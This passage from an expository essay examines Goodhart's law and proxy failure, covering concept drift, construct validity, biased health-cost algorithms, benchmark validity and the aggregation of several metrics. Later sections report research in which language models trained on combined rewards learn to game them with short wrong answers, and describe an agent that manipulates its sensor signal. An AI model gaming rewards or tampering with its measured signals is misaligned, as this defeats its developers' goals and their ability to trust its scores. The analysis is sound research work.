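Engineers who maintain predictive models call the general problem *concept drift*, a change over time in the relation between a model's inputs, x, and the labels it has to predict, y. This means that the conditional probability P(y | x) changes. A change in only the mix of inputs, P(x), is usually called covariate shift.

The landline example shows why the difference matters. Let x be whether a household has a landline and y whether it has telephone access. The metric failed because P(y | x) changed. At first, none of the 10 households without a landline could make calls, but later 58 of the 60 could. The share of households without a landline also rose, from 10% to 60%, but this change in the mix of inputs would not have made the metric inaccurate on its own. If none of the 60 had telephone access, the landline count and the number of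 households with access would both have been 40.

Concept drift includes changes in people's standards as well as changes in the facts, because both alter which label goes with which input. Retraining on fresh labels adapts a model to either kind of change but doesn't show which one occurred.

Statisticians who work with questionnaires ask whether a scale has *measurement invariance* over time, meaning that people with the same underlying trait would give the same answers at both dates, apart from random error. Imagine a scale of social contact made up of several questions, one of them about how often people telephone their friends. A standard model is

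answer = τ + λη + error,

where η is the person's actual amount of social contact, λ is how strongly the answer depends on it, and τ is the answer to expect when η is zero. Each question has its own τ and λ. Statisticians first fit the model with these values free to differ between the two dates, then fit it again with the λs equal across dates, and then with the τs equal as well. If a restriction makes the fit clearly worse, the scale has changed. When people switch from calls to text messages, equally sociable people report fewer calls, so τ falls for the telephone question and not for the others. The researchers can then allow for that question and compare the two dates on the rest.

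This test compares questions with each other. If all the answers shift just as they would if people had become less sociable, the model will count the shift as a change in the people. The test can't be used on a single-number metric, such as landlines per 100 households, because there is nothing to compare it with.

Fixed human scores can help detect this kind of drift. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, considers companies that use one language model to judge another's output. If the scores fall, either the product has become worse or the judge's provider has quietly updated the judge. Li sets aside some old outputs with fixed human scores and has the current judge rescore one of them at regular intervals. A decline in the product can't affect these old outputs, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones changes, the judge must have changed.

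When Li replaced the judge with another version, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. After a switch to stricter scoring instructions, it identified the right cause in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative, repeating a significance test after each new score, raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

Using fixed human scores also limits the method, because they show only whether the judge still agrees with what people thought when they did the scoring. If those people have since changed their minds, as some participants in the grading study did within one session, a judge can pass every check while applying a standard they no longer hold.

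### Goals stated in an abandoned picture of the world

An agent's goal can lose its clear meaning as the agent learns. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers agents whose goals are utility functions, which assign a value to each possible state of the world. An agent's *ontology* is its model of what those states are. For example, an agent that uses classical physics might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its utility function may no longer apply to any state in its new ontology. This is an *ontological crisis*, and the agent has to resolve it before it can plan.

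The proposed solution is to translate the old goal into the new model. In one example, an agent believes a corridor has four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns there are five. A program searches for the translation under which each model best predicts the movements and observations that occur in the other. The best translation it found matches each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and the second and fourth places to the two old inner places. It splits the middle place almost evenly between those two. The right-hand end keeps its value of 1 and everywhere else gets 0, as most people would expect.

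A different goal would have made the result less reassuring. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the same translation would give the new second place a value of 1 and the middle place about 0.5. The original goal doesn't determine whether 0.5 is the right value for the middle place. The paper calls the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models.

An agent could avoid the crisis if its goal referred only to its own sensory inputs, because those stay the same whatever it comes to believe about the world. But de Blanc points out that such a signal is only a proxy for the changes the agent's builders care about, and the agent may try to manipulate it. The thermostat's controller had such a goal, and it manipulated the signal by warming the sensor.

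### Whether drift is a Goodhart effect

Of the four categories, drift most resembles the change-of-regime form of the extremal effect, because the gap between goal and metric in the landline country switches from 0 to 58. But in Manheim and Garrabrant's model, selection on the metric pushes the system across the boundary between regimes. In the landline country, the boundary moved while the officials stayed where they were, so the usual remedy for extremal effects, stopping short of extreme scores, would not have helped them.

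Drift without pressure fails the first step of the test for a reduction, just as a corroding sensor does. Adding the date to the description of each state, as one can add the warmth of the thermostat's sensor, would place the change of regime between an early state and a late one. The drift would still fail that step, because no official selected the later date, which would have come anyway.

Drift does not become a Goodhart effect just because people use the metric. Suppose the officials of the later generation pay for new landlines wherever the count is lowest. They will spend most of the money on households that already have mobile phones. That is a waste, but their optimization did not make the proxy outdated. Excluding drift seems reasonable, since the remedy is to review the metric, and optimizing it less would leave it just as outdated. But this depends on how Goodhart effects are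 defined. Mateusz's rival scheme traces Goodhart problems to mistaken beliefs, including beliefs that have gone out of date, so it can cover at least some drift.

An ontological crisis falls outside the 2018 definition for another reason. That definition concerns a relationship between a metric and a goal, and the formal setting assumes that the goal assigns a number to every state. After the crisis, the goal assigns no number to some states, so the relationship is no longer defined.

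Pressure can also speed up drift, and then the definition does apply. Duca describes M1 in the 1970s as the primary monetary aggregate that the Federal Reserve monitored, until shifts in the demand for money led it to switch to M2. Porter and colleagues found that high interest rates gave firms a stronger reason to adopt new ways of holding less cash. To the extent that the Federal Reserve raised rates to slow M1, it helped drive money into forms that M1 did not count. That part of the breakdown is causal if one attributes it to the Federal Reserve's action, and adversarial if one attributes it to firms pursuing their own goals. Other causes, such as cheaper transfers and better information systems, would probably have weakened M1 anyway. Nobody has separated their effect from the effect of the Federal Reserve's pressure in these figures.

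Comparing a metric under pressure with a similar one that people merely record could, in principle, separate drift caused by optimization from random change. Goodhart's observation that the breakdown seemed worst for whichever definition of money the authorities had targeted is evidence of this type. The American figures fit this pattern only loosely. The prediction error in early 1979 was 15.5% for M1 and 10.0% for M2, but M2 contained M1, and checking deposits may have been the easiest kind of money to replace. John and colleagues would expect both processes at once, since they hold that optimization steers a system towards the conditions in which proxy and goal diverge, in addition to the effects of random change.

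In other cases, pressure on the metric hides the drift. If the officials had paid the telephone company to keep landlines at 90 per 100 households, it might have given lines away to people who never used them. The figure would have stayed at 90, and nobody would have had a reason to ask what it still measured. Giving away unused lines is a cobra effect, but the underlying spread of mobile phones is not, and the figure would reveal neither. A participant in the grading study hid drift in a similar way, on a small scale and without any reward, by twice marking an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks. This made the person's criteria look steadier in the record than they were.

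The four categories are hardest to apply when optimization changes the goal. Zhang and colleagues cite research on recommender systems in which users' preferences drift as they adapt to the content they consume. If a system that selects content for clicks changes what people want, and clicks no longer track what they want, optimization has caused the break, so the definition does not exclude it. Treating people's standards as part of the state makes the effect causal or adversarial, depending on whose system it is. But whether anything has gone wrong depends on whether one judges the outcome by what people wanted before or by what they want now. The 2018 paper assumes that the regulator's goal stays the same, so it provides no way to choose between the two.

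## Proxies that never tracked the goal

Some metrics are poor guides from the day someone adopts them, unlike those that start out good and go out of date. For example, research evaluators often measure an academic's contribution to society by counting public appearances or citations in policy documents. In *Proxy failures in practice*, Kapeller, Pühringer and colleagues (2024) object that such counts hardly show whether the academic's influence does any good. Eugenicists had a huge audience in the 1920s, and they would have scored highly on a count of public appearances even if none of them had tried to raise their score.

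Their commentary, published with the article by John and colleagues, argues that many failing proxies lack the feedback loop that, in the article's theory, pushes a proxy away from its goal. Treating these proxies as good measures that went bad under pressure misdiagnoses the failure and can lead to the wrong remedy. Giving public appearances less weight might make them a good measure again if they had once been one, but if they never were, evaluators need a different measure.

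*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a study in which two researchers looked for the factors in patients' records that best predicted a stroke. Several of the strongest, such as accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, made no sense as risk factors. The records showed who had seen a doctor, had the right tests and received the billing code for a stroke, not who had actually had one. The model was therefore largely picking out people who used a lot of health care. The paper is organized around Goodhart's law, but the billing code had mixed up strokes with the use of health care from the start, without any pressure to distort it.

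### Construct validity

Psychologists were studying this problem long before Goodhart. They call something nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence, a *construct*. *Construct validity* is how well a measure captures the construct it is meant to measure.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) distinguishes construct validity from three simpler kinds. A test has *predictive validity* if it forecasts something the tester cares about. An employer may not care whether applicants can manipulate blocks, but a block test is useful if it predicts how well they will work. A test has *concurrent validity* if it agrees with another measure taken at about the same time, as when a multiple-choice spelling test gives the same results as dictation. It has *content validity* if its questions are a fair sample of everything the tester wants to cover. Each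 kind needs an accepted standard, such as job performance, dictation or an agreed range of questions, and construct validity matters when no such standard is good enough.

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. It also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of the students' tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Together, these results fit anxiety and count against ambition, which no single correlation could have shown.

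In *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), Jacobs and Wallach brought these ideas to computing. They argue that many unfair results of computer systems come from a mismatch between a construct and the number used to measure it. One of their examples is COMPAS, which rates defendants' risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, but the police don't catch everyone who reoffends.

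Their framework has seven kinds of construct validity, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, lists. A school district that rates teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores would have to answer a question about each:

- *Face validity:* Do the ratings look plausible?
- *Content validity:* Do test scores cover everything that makes a teacher effective?
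- *Convergent validity:* Do the ratings agree with other measures of effectiveness, such as classroom observation?
- *Discriminant validity:* Do the ratings also pick up something else, such as parents' income?
- *Predictive validity:* Do the ratings predict things they should, such as how pupils do in later years?
- *Hypothesis validity:* Do the ratings fit what researchers already know about effective teaching?
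- *Consequential validity:* What happens when the district uses the ratings?

The last kind goes back to the psychologist Samuel Messick. According to *Position* (2025), he argued that the consequences of a measure are fundamental to its validity. If teachers drill pupils for a test because the district ranks teachers by it, the drilling is both such a consequence and a Goodhart effect. But the ratings could fail any of the other six validity tests before any teacher knew about them.

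### How a bad proxy passes for a good one

People usually adopt a metric because they have seen some correlation that seemed to support it, but a real correlation can mislead them in several ways.

The correlation between a proxy and its goal may exist only in the sample examined. Suppose a language school has 400 former students. Half used its app, and half of both users and non-users became fluent, so app use has no correlation with fluency. The school surveys them all, and everyone replies except 90 of the 100 app users who did not become fluent. Among those who reply, 91% of app users are fluent, compared with 50% of the others, and the correlation is about 0.41.

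A correlation may also hold across a population but not within groups. In a primary school, taller children read better because they are older. A head teacher who picked the tallest children in the school would get good readers, but the tallest children in a class of eight-year-olds may read no better than their classmates.

Finally, people may infer a correlation through a middle variable. If A correlates with B, and B correlates with C, it is tempting to conclude that A correlates with C. Suppose that both known correlations are 0.6, and that each variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. We can then write

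A = 0.6B + 0.8U and C = 0.6B + 0.8V,

where U and V are the parts of A and C that have no correlation with B, also scaled to a variance of 1. The correlation between A and C is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 × (the correlation between U and V).

The two known correlations don't limit the correlation between U and V, which can be anything from −1 to 1. The correlation between A and C can therefore be anywhere from 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28 to 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Two positive correlations guarantee a positive third correlation only if their squares add up to more than 1. For two correlations of 0.7, the squares add up to only 0.98, but two correlations of 0.8 guarantee that the third is at least 0.28.

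Manheim gives an example from basketball. Taller people and well-coordinated people are both better at it, but other things being equal, taller people tend to be less coordinated. Basketball skill is the middle variable, and using it to infer that height is a sign of coordination would get the relationship backwards.

Researchers make a similar inference when they justify a new test by its agreement with an old one. Cronbach and Meehl quote a proposal that, if a new test predicts scores on a well-established test, psychologists may use the older test's record for the new one. They object that this is accurate only if the two tests correlate so highly that they share almost all their reliable variance. For example, if a new test correlates 0.8 with an old one, and the old one correlates 0.5 with job performance, the new test's correlation with job performance could be anything from −0.12 to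 0.92.

### Health costs and health needs

American health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who would benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients with risk scores in the top 3% for enrolment, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile.

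The study compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical records from 2013 to 2015. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. This raised the proportion of Black patients in the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

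The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, without using race as an input, and was about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The study suggests several reasons, including poverty, discrimination and distrust of the health system. Accurate cost predictions therefore understated how much care Black patients needed.

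To find out how much the choice of proxy mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm rated highest.

| What the algorithm predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
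| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first of the three algorithms to the last, though any of them might have seemed acceptable by the usual standards of accuracy. Doctors did little to correct the original algorithm. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

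The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company changed the algorithm to predict a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include such improvements in a later version.

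### Benchmarks for language models

Developers compare language models by their scores on benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well benchmark creators justify their claims about what their benchmarks measure. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024. A keyword search, screening by a language model and a final check by experts narrowed these to 445 papers that each introduced a benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then answered a set of questions about each paper.

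Almost every paper had at least one weakness. While 78.2% defined what they were measuring, nearly half of those definitions were of contested ideas, such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. In 12.3% of cases, all the tasks came from data that happened to be easy to get.

When data is chosen for convenience, a correlation can depend on the sample, as in the language school. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score may not carry over to problems with awkward numbers. Benchmarks can also measure skills other than the one they are meant to test. About a fifth of them require answers in a particular format, so a model that can solve a problem may still lose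 the point for its formatting.

These percentages are approximate, since pairs of reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately. A benchmark without published evidence of validity may still be valid. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one way to check. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, and scores on these benchmarks should correlate less with scores on benchmarks for other abilities.

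### Poor measurement in psychology

Psychologists have had the concept of construct validity for 70 years, but many neglect it. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. Higgins, Gillett and colleagues (2024) try to explain why in *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science*, another commentary on the article by John and colleagues.

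Their main example is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, a common measure of the ability to understand other people. Researchers add up the answers to its 36 questions, which makes sense if all the questions measure one ability. But studies of several language versions found that a single ability explains the answers poorly. A meta-analysis also found that in half the samples, the answers were less consistent than psychologists conventionally require. Researchers still use the total score to compare different populations.

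Higgins and colleagues blame what they call *proxy pruning*. Good evidence that a measure is valid comes from many sources, but researchers drop the kinds that are difficult to report. In research on well-being, for example, some consider a measure better if it correlates more strongly with income, governance and freedom. They have no clear reason to think so unless they first decide whether well-being means happiness, life satisfaction or something else.

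In their reply to the commentaries, John and colleagues accept that their original definition covered only *closed* proxy failure, in which optimization makes a proxy worse. It left out *open* proxy failure, in which the proxy is poor for reasons outside the optimization. They consider the psychology example open because psychologists' efforts to understand the mind did not make the tests poor. But they say it becomes closed if the goal is to publish valid findings, since competition for journal space may favour simple scores over valid ones.

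John and colleagues think the distinction matters because the two kinds of failure can call for opposite responses. Relying more on a proxy tends to make closed failure worse, but may help when the failure is open. They discuss the complaint that quotas against racism and sexism do nothing for the many people they don't reach, and reply that this is a reason for more quotas. Relying more on a proxy is sound advice if the proxy serves the goal but doesn't go far enough. It would be bad advice for a test unrelated to the ability it supposedly measures, and worse for one that gives higher scores to people with less of that ability.

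### Whether an invalid proxy can cause a Goodhart effect

A proxy that never had any relationship to the goal falls outside the 2018 definition, because there is no relationship for optimization to break. If the language school makes everyone use its app, it will waste money, but app use and fluency will be as unrelated as they were before. The school saw a correlation among the students who replied to its survey and wrongly assumed that it held for all its students. This is not a change of regime, even though the correlation was absent among the other students, because selecting for app use did not take the school out of a range where the correlation held.

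A proxy with a negative relationship to the goal also falls outside the definition. Suppose a regulator infers through a middle variable that A is a good proxy for C, when the actual correlation is −0.28. If both are normally distributed and the regulator picks the top 1% on A, the chosen cases will average about 0.75 standard deviations below the mean on C, as the true correlation predicts. The relationship was negative from the start, so selection pressure did not reverse it.

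Weak positive relationships fit the regressional category, but the classification is not very informative. If a proxy correlates 0.1 with the goal, the top 1% on the proxy will average only about 0.27 standard deviations above the mean on the goal, and the correlation within that group will fall to about 0.03. Selection has weakened the relationship, so the definition applies. But it is more useful to know that the proxy accounted for only 1% of the variation in the goal before anyone selected on it.

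An invalid proxy can also cause a serious Goodhart effect if its relationship to the goal is spurious. Manheim describes a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and decides to base part of the grade on the number of questions. Perhaps interest in the subject leads students both to ask questions and to learn. Once questions earn marks, students may ask them for the marks and disrupt the lesson. Manheim calls a metric invalid if it has no causal relationship to the goal, but the number of questions did correlate with learning until the teacher rewarded it. The failure is causal, because the teacher ignored a shared cause, or a cobra effect if the students count as agents with their own goals.

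Health costs are a mixed case. Sicker patients cost more, so the proxy was related to the goal, but access to care also affects costs. Choosing the patients with the highest predicted costs therefore selects partly for good access, which is a regressional effect if access behaves like noise. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score across the whole range of scores, so selecting the highest scores did not create the racial gap.

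One can reply that optimization still matters, because it turns a harmless error into a harmful one. A biased risk score that nobody uses does not deprive anyone of care. In the example with a correlation of −0.28, choosing cases at random leaves the average of C unchanged, choosing the top half on A lowers it by about 0.22 standard deviations, and choosing the top 1% lowers it by 0.75. Anyone about to optimize a metric therefore has good reason to check its validity first.

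The reply is right about the harm, but as with the outdated landline count, harm from using a bad proxy is not in itself a Goodhart effect. The two problems also have different remedies. If the hospital had raised its threshold and enrolled fewer patients by predicted cost, the racial gap would have remained, whereas predicting something closer to health removed most of it.

Blaming Goodhart's law for a failure therefore requires evidence that the metric tracked the goal before people began optimizing the metric. That evidence is often missing. Nearly half of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed presented no evidence of their benchmark's construct validity. If one of those benchmarks turns out to be misleading after years of use, it may be impossible to tell whether optimization made it misleading or it never tracked the goal.

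## Combining several metrics into one target

Even when every metric is valid, a score that combines them can mislead. Suppose a translation agency has a budget of 10 to spend on speed and accuracy. A unit of speed costs 1 and a unit of accuracy costs 2. The client measures both without error and pays according to their sum. But the translation's value to the client equals the lower of the two, because a fast translation full of mistakes is as useless as a perfect one that comes too late. The agency gets the highest sum by buying 10 units of speed and no accuracy, which gives a sum of 10 and a value of 0. Buying 3.33 units of each would lower the sum to 6.67 but raise the value to 3.33.

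Both measurements are exact, so the fault lies in the *aggregation rule*, the formula that turns several metrics into one score or ranking. Different weights would not help. If the client counts each unit of accuracy w times, one unit of budget buys either 1 point through speed or w/2 points through accuracy. The agency therefore buys only speed when w is below 2 and only accuracy when w is above 2. When w is 2, every way of spending the whole budget scores 10, so the agency has no reason to choose the balanced one.

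Manheim points out that a weighted sum of height, athleticism, skill and experience should pick out good basketball players better than height alone. Metrics that call for different behaviour are also harder to game at the same time, though he adds that a complex score makes it harder for its designers to see how people might game it.

Two autumn 2026 papers on training language models argue that combining rewards can cause reward hacking even when no single reward is flawed. They come closest to claiming that aggregation is a separate kind of failure, but neither proposes a fifth Goodhart category, so an argument for one also needs support from economics and voting theory.

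### Effort shifts to the task that pays

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled employees who divide their effort among several tasks. The employer can't observe effort, only measures of the results, and some tasks may have no measure. Employees do some work on each task even without a bonus, but putting more effort into one can make it harder to put effort into another. The employer decides how much pay to tie to each measure.

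One of their examples is teaching. A school can test pupils' basic skills, but it can't easily measure their curiosity. If the test is exact, the best bonus per unit of effort on basic skills is

b = V₁ − kV₂.

Here V₁ is the value of another unit of effort on basic skills, V₂ is the value of another unit on curiosity, and k is how much effort teachers withdraw from curiosity for each unit they add to basic skills. Suppose V₁ is 10 and V₂ is 15. If the tasks don't compete, k is 0 and the school should pay the full 10. If k is 0.4, it should pay only 4. If all the extra effort comes out of curiosity, k is 1 and the formula gives −5, so any bonus does harm. If teachers dislike risk, noise in the test would be a reason to pay even less, but the result doesn't depend on noise.

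Holmström and Milgrom also describe a case in which the best contract is a fixed wage, even for an employee who doesn't mind risk. This happens when the employee must divide their attention between tasks and the unmeasured task is essential.

Measuring every task does not remove the problem. The translation client measures both qualities, and the agency still buys only speed.

### Training language models on several rewards

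Developers often train a language model on a reward for correct answers plus rewards for other qualities, such as brevity or correct formatting. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) analyse a model that chooses between two main strategies. With the numbers from one of their simulations, a quick answer is always short and is correct 10% of the time, while a careful answer is correct 91% of the time and short 10% of the time. If correctness and brevity each earn 1 point, the quick answer averages 1.1 points and the careful answer 1.01, so the combined reward favours the quick answer even though it is usually wrong.

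They prove that when the extra reward is easier to earn in this way, training ends with the model always giving quick answers, whatever it preferred at the start. The proof covers every rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for earning only one of them. It considers the average training step and ignores random variation. It also assumes training with GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each problem and learns from how many standard deviations each answer's reward lies from the group's average.

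In their main experiments, Li and colleagues trained two sizes of the Qwen3 model on hard mathematics problems. The main reward was for a correct final answer. The extra reward was either for answers shorter than 200 tokens (word fragments) or for negative final answers, a deliberately useless signal. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. The table shows the share of new problems that the larger model solved in at least one of four attempts, which was 0.076 before training.

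| How the two rewards entered training | With brevity reward | With negative-answer reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Simple average | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Lower of the two | 0.219 | 0.051 |
| Constrained optimization | 0.222 | 0.040 |
| Each normalized, then added | 0.217 | 0.021 |
| Extra reward only if correct | 0.581 | 0.632 |

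With the brevity reward, every rule but the last produced answers averaging nine tokens, little more than a guess. The last rule, which Li and colleagues propose, gives 0 points for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a correct long one and 1 for a correct short one. Compared with training on correctness alone, it made answers 44% shorter but lowered the share of problems solved by about five percentage points. The results were similar for programming. When the extra reward went to programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, averaging the rewards lowered the larger model's share of problems solved from 0.459 before training to 0.350, while their conditional rule raised it to 0.595.

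Small weights were unreliable because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. If none of a group's answers is correct, the rewards are all either 0 or 0.1, and the division makes that difference as large as if they were 0 or 1. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 prevented a collapse with the larger model and the negative-answer reward, but with the smaller model the share fell to 0.040, compared with 0.481 when only correctness was rewarded.

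The conditional rule needs one reward to take priority. Li and colleagues choose it by briefly training the model on each reward alone and picking the one that changes the model least. This method picked correctness in all their tests, but the conditional rule doesn't cover cases where two components matter equally, as they do to the translation client. The rule resembles *lexicographic* order, in which a lower-priority reward counts only when higher-priority ones are tied. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this order as one of five standard ways of combining rewards.

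A month earlier, *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) had reported a similar collapse with three rewards, for accuracy, format and length. With equal weights, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 in five training steps, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. A wrong answer could still earn 2 of the 3 points by meeting the format and length requirements. The next table gives average scores, out of 100, on three sets of mathematics problems.

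| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| More weight on rewards that are improving | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| More weight on rewards that lag, fluctuate or stall | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

The last row shows the method Yuan and colleagues propose. It has the best accuracy but a lower average than equal weights. The aggregation rule is flawed, because ranking the models by average puts one that gets 37.5% of problems right above one that gets 60.7%.

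The model in the third row did better than the equal-weights model on all three measures, so training with equal weights had also failed to find the best available average. Yuan and colleagues describe the equal-weights model as trapped in a local optimum, because once nearly all its answers are short guesses, it has few correct ones to learn from. Something similar probably happened when Li and colleagues trained on the lower of the two rewards. Their conditional rule produced answers that were both correct and short 33% of the time, compared with 21% for the rule that rewarded exactly that combination. Failures like these come from the training method as well as the formula, and a better search could reduce them without changing the goal or any metric.

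The collapse also did not happen in every case. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, equal weights raised the accuracy of a second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, from 8.5% to 15.9%. When the rewards were for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together, equal weights did almost as well as the new method.

The evidence on normalizing rewards separately before adding them is mixed. Suppose one pair of answers earns totals of 0 and 1, and another pair earns 0 and 2 because the better answer satisfies two rewards. Adding first and normalizing afterwards gives the model the same signal for both pairs. Normalizing each reward first makes the second pair's difference twice as large. *GDPO* (2026) introduced such a method and reported that a model learning to use software tools improved more on both format and correctness. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the same method raised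 accuracy under equal weights from 37.5% to 52.5%, still below the untrained model's 55.9%. A related method did not prevent the collapse that Li and colleagues observed.

Earlier research mostly addressed errors in the rewards themselves. In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed a constrained method that keeps each reward from rising past the point where it stops being useful, and found that this point depends on how the rewards correlate. When Li and colleagues adapted the method, it did not prevent the collapse in their tests. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combined several reward models trained to predict the same preferences. Giving each answer the lowest score from any of the models practically eliminated over-optimization when the developer picked the best of many answers. This works well there because the models all estimate one quantity, and an answer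 that exploits an error in one estimate may not exploit the others. That reasoning does not apply to correctness and brevity, which are different quantities, because a low score for brevity is not evidence that an answer is wrong.

### A new formula for the Human Development Index

Replacing a sum with a rule that rewards balance can create trade-offs that are just as hard to defend. The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person. Until 2010 it was the ordinary average of three scores, so a high enough income score could offset poor health. The 2010 version multiplied the three scores and took the cube root, which penalizes a country for a very low score in any one of them.

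The economist Martin Ravallion, in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), calculated how much extra annual income per person would raise the new index as much as one more year of life expectancy. The answer ranged from $0.51 in Zimbabwe to almost $9,000 in the richest countries. The formula behind these figures is

value of a year = Y × ln(Y/163) / (E − 20),

where Y is annual income per person in dollars, E is life expectancy, and 163 and 20 are the minimum values in the 2010 index. Zimbabwe's income was about $176 and its life expectancy 47, which gives roughly $0.50. Its income was so close to the minimum that its income score was almost zero, and in a product, a small increase in a very low score has a large effect. The old formula valued a year at about a tenth of annual income per person, or about $18 in Zimbabwe.

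A poor country whose health system was collapsing could therefore have improved its position on the new index with a little economic growth. Ravallion argued that a different formula could have avoided most of this problem while still making it harder for one component to substitute for another. His criticism is about what the index implies, so it would hold even if no government had ever tried to raise its score.

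### Attributes that the score leaves out

A combined score also gives zero weight to everything it omits. Manheim notes that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science, art and physical education make up 0%. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* how harmful such omissions can become.

In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and utility U rises with each of them. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states s are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so once the world reaches that limit, increasing one attribute means reducing another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. A robot maximizes a proxy that rises with J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and does not depend on the rest.

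If the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score.

That minimum might still be tolerable, and their main theorem gives the conditions under which it is not. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, maximizing the proxy will eventually bring utility down to any chosen level, however low, or below it. This holds for every incomplete proxy if and only if, for each level of utility, the possible states that reach at least that level form a *compact* (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. The condition is met, for example, if each attribute brings less and less benefit, relative to what it uses up, as it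 grows.

Their example is a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 3 each and the others at 6.4 each, so utility is about 18.8. As the system moves resources into revenue and engagement, utility rises to its maximum of 20, when all four are at 5, then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach 0. The proxy rises throughout, from 6 to 10 to 14.1.

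The damage in this example is limited if attributes can't fall below zero. The theorem's unlimited losses occur only if an attribute can become extremely bad and the robot keeps optimizing until it does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a robot can avoid the loss by keeping the omitted attributes constant, but acknowledge that this is difficult when the attributes are numerous and unknown. They also propose that people revise the proxy as the robot works.

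### Metrics that rank systems in a circle

Sometimes several metrics do not yield a consistent ranking. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) compared language models on formal logic questions by accuracy, response time and answer length, counting shorter times and answers as better.

| Place | Accuracy | Time | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | GPT-4 (65%) | Qwen1.5 (0.32 s) | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) |
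| 2nd | Qwen1.5 (49%) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 s) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) |
| 3rd | GPT-3.5 (40%) | GPT-4 (0.49 s) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, and Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time. But GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. If the winner of each comparison is the model that does better on most metrics, every model loses to one of the others.

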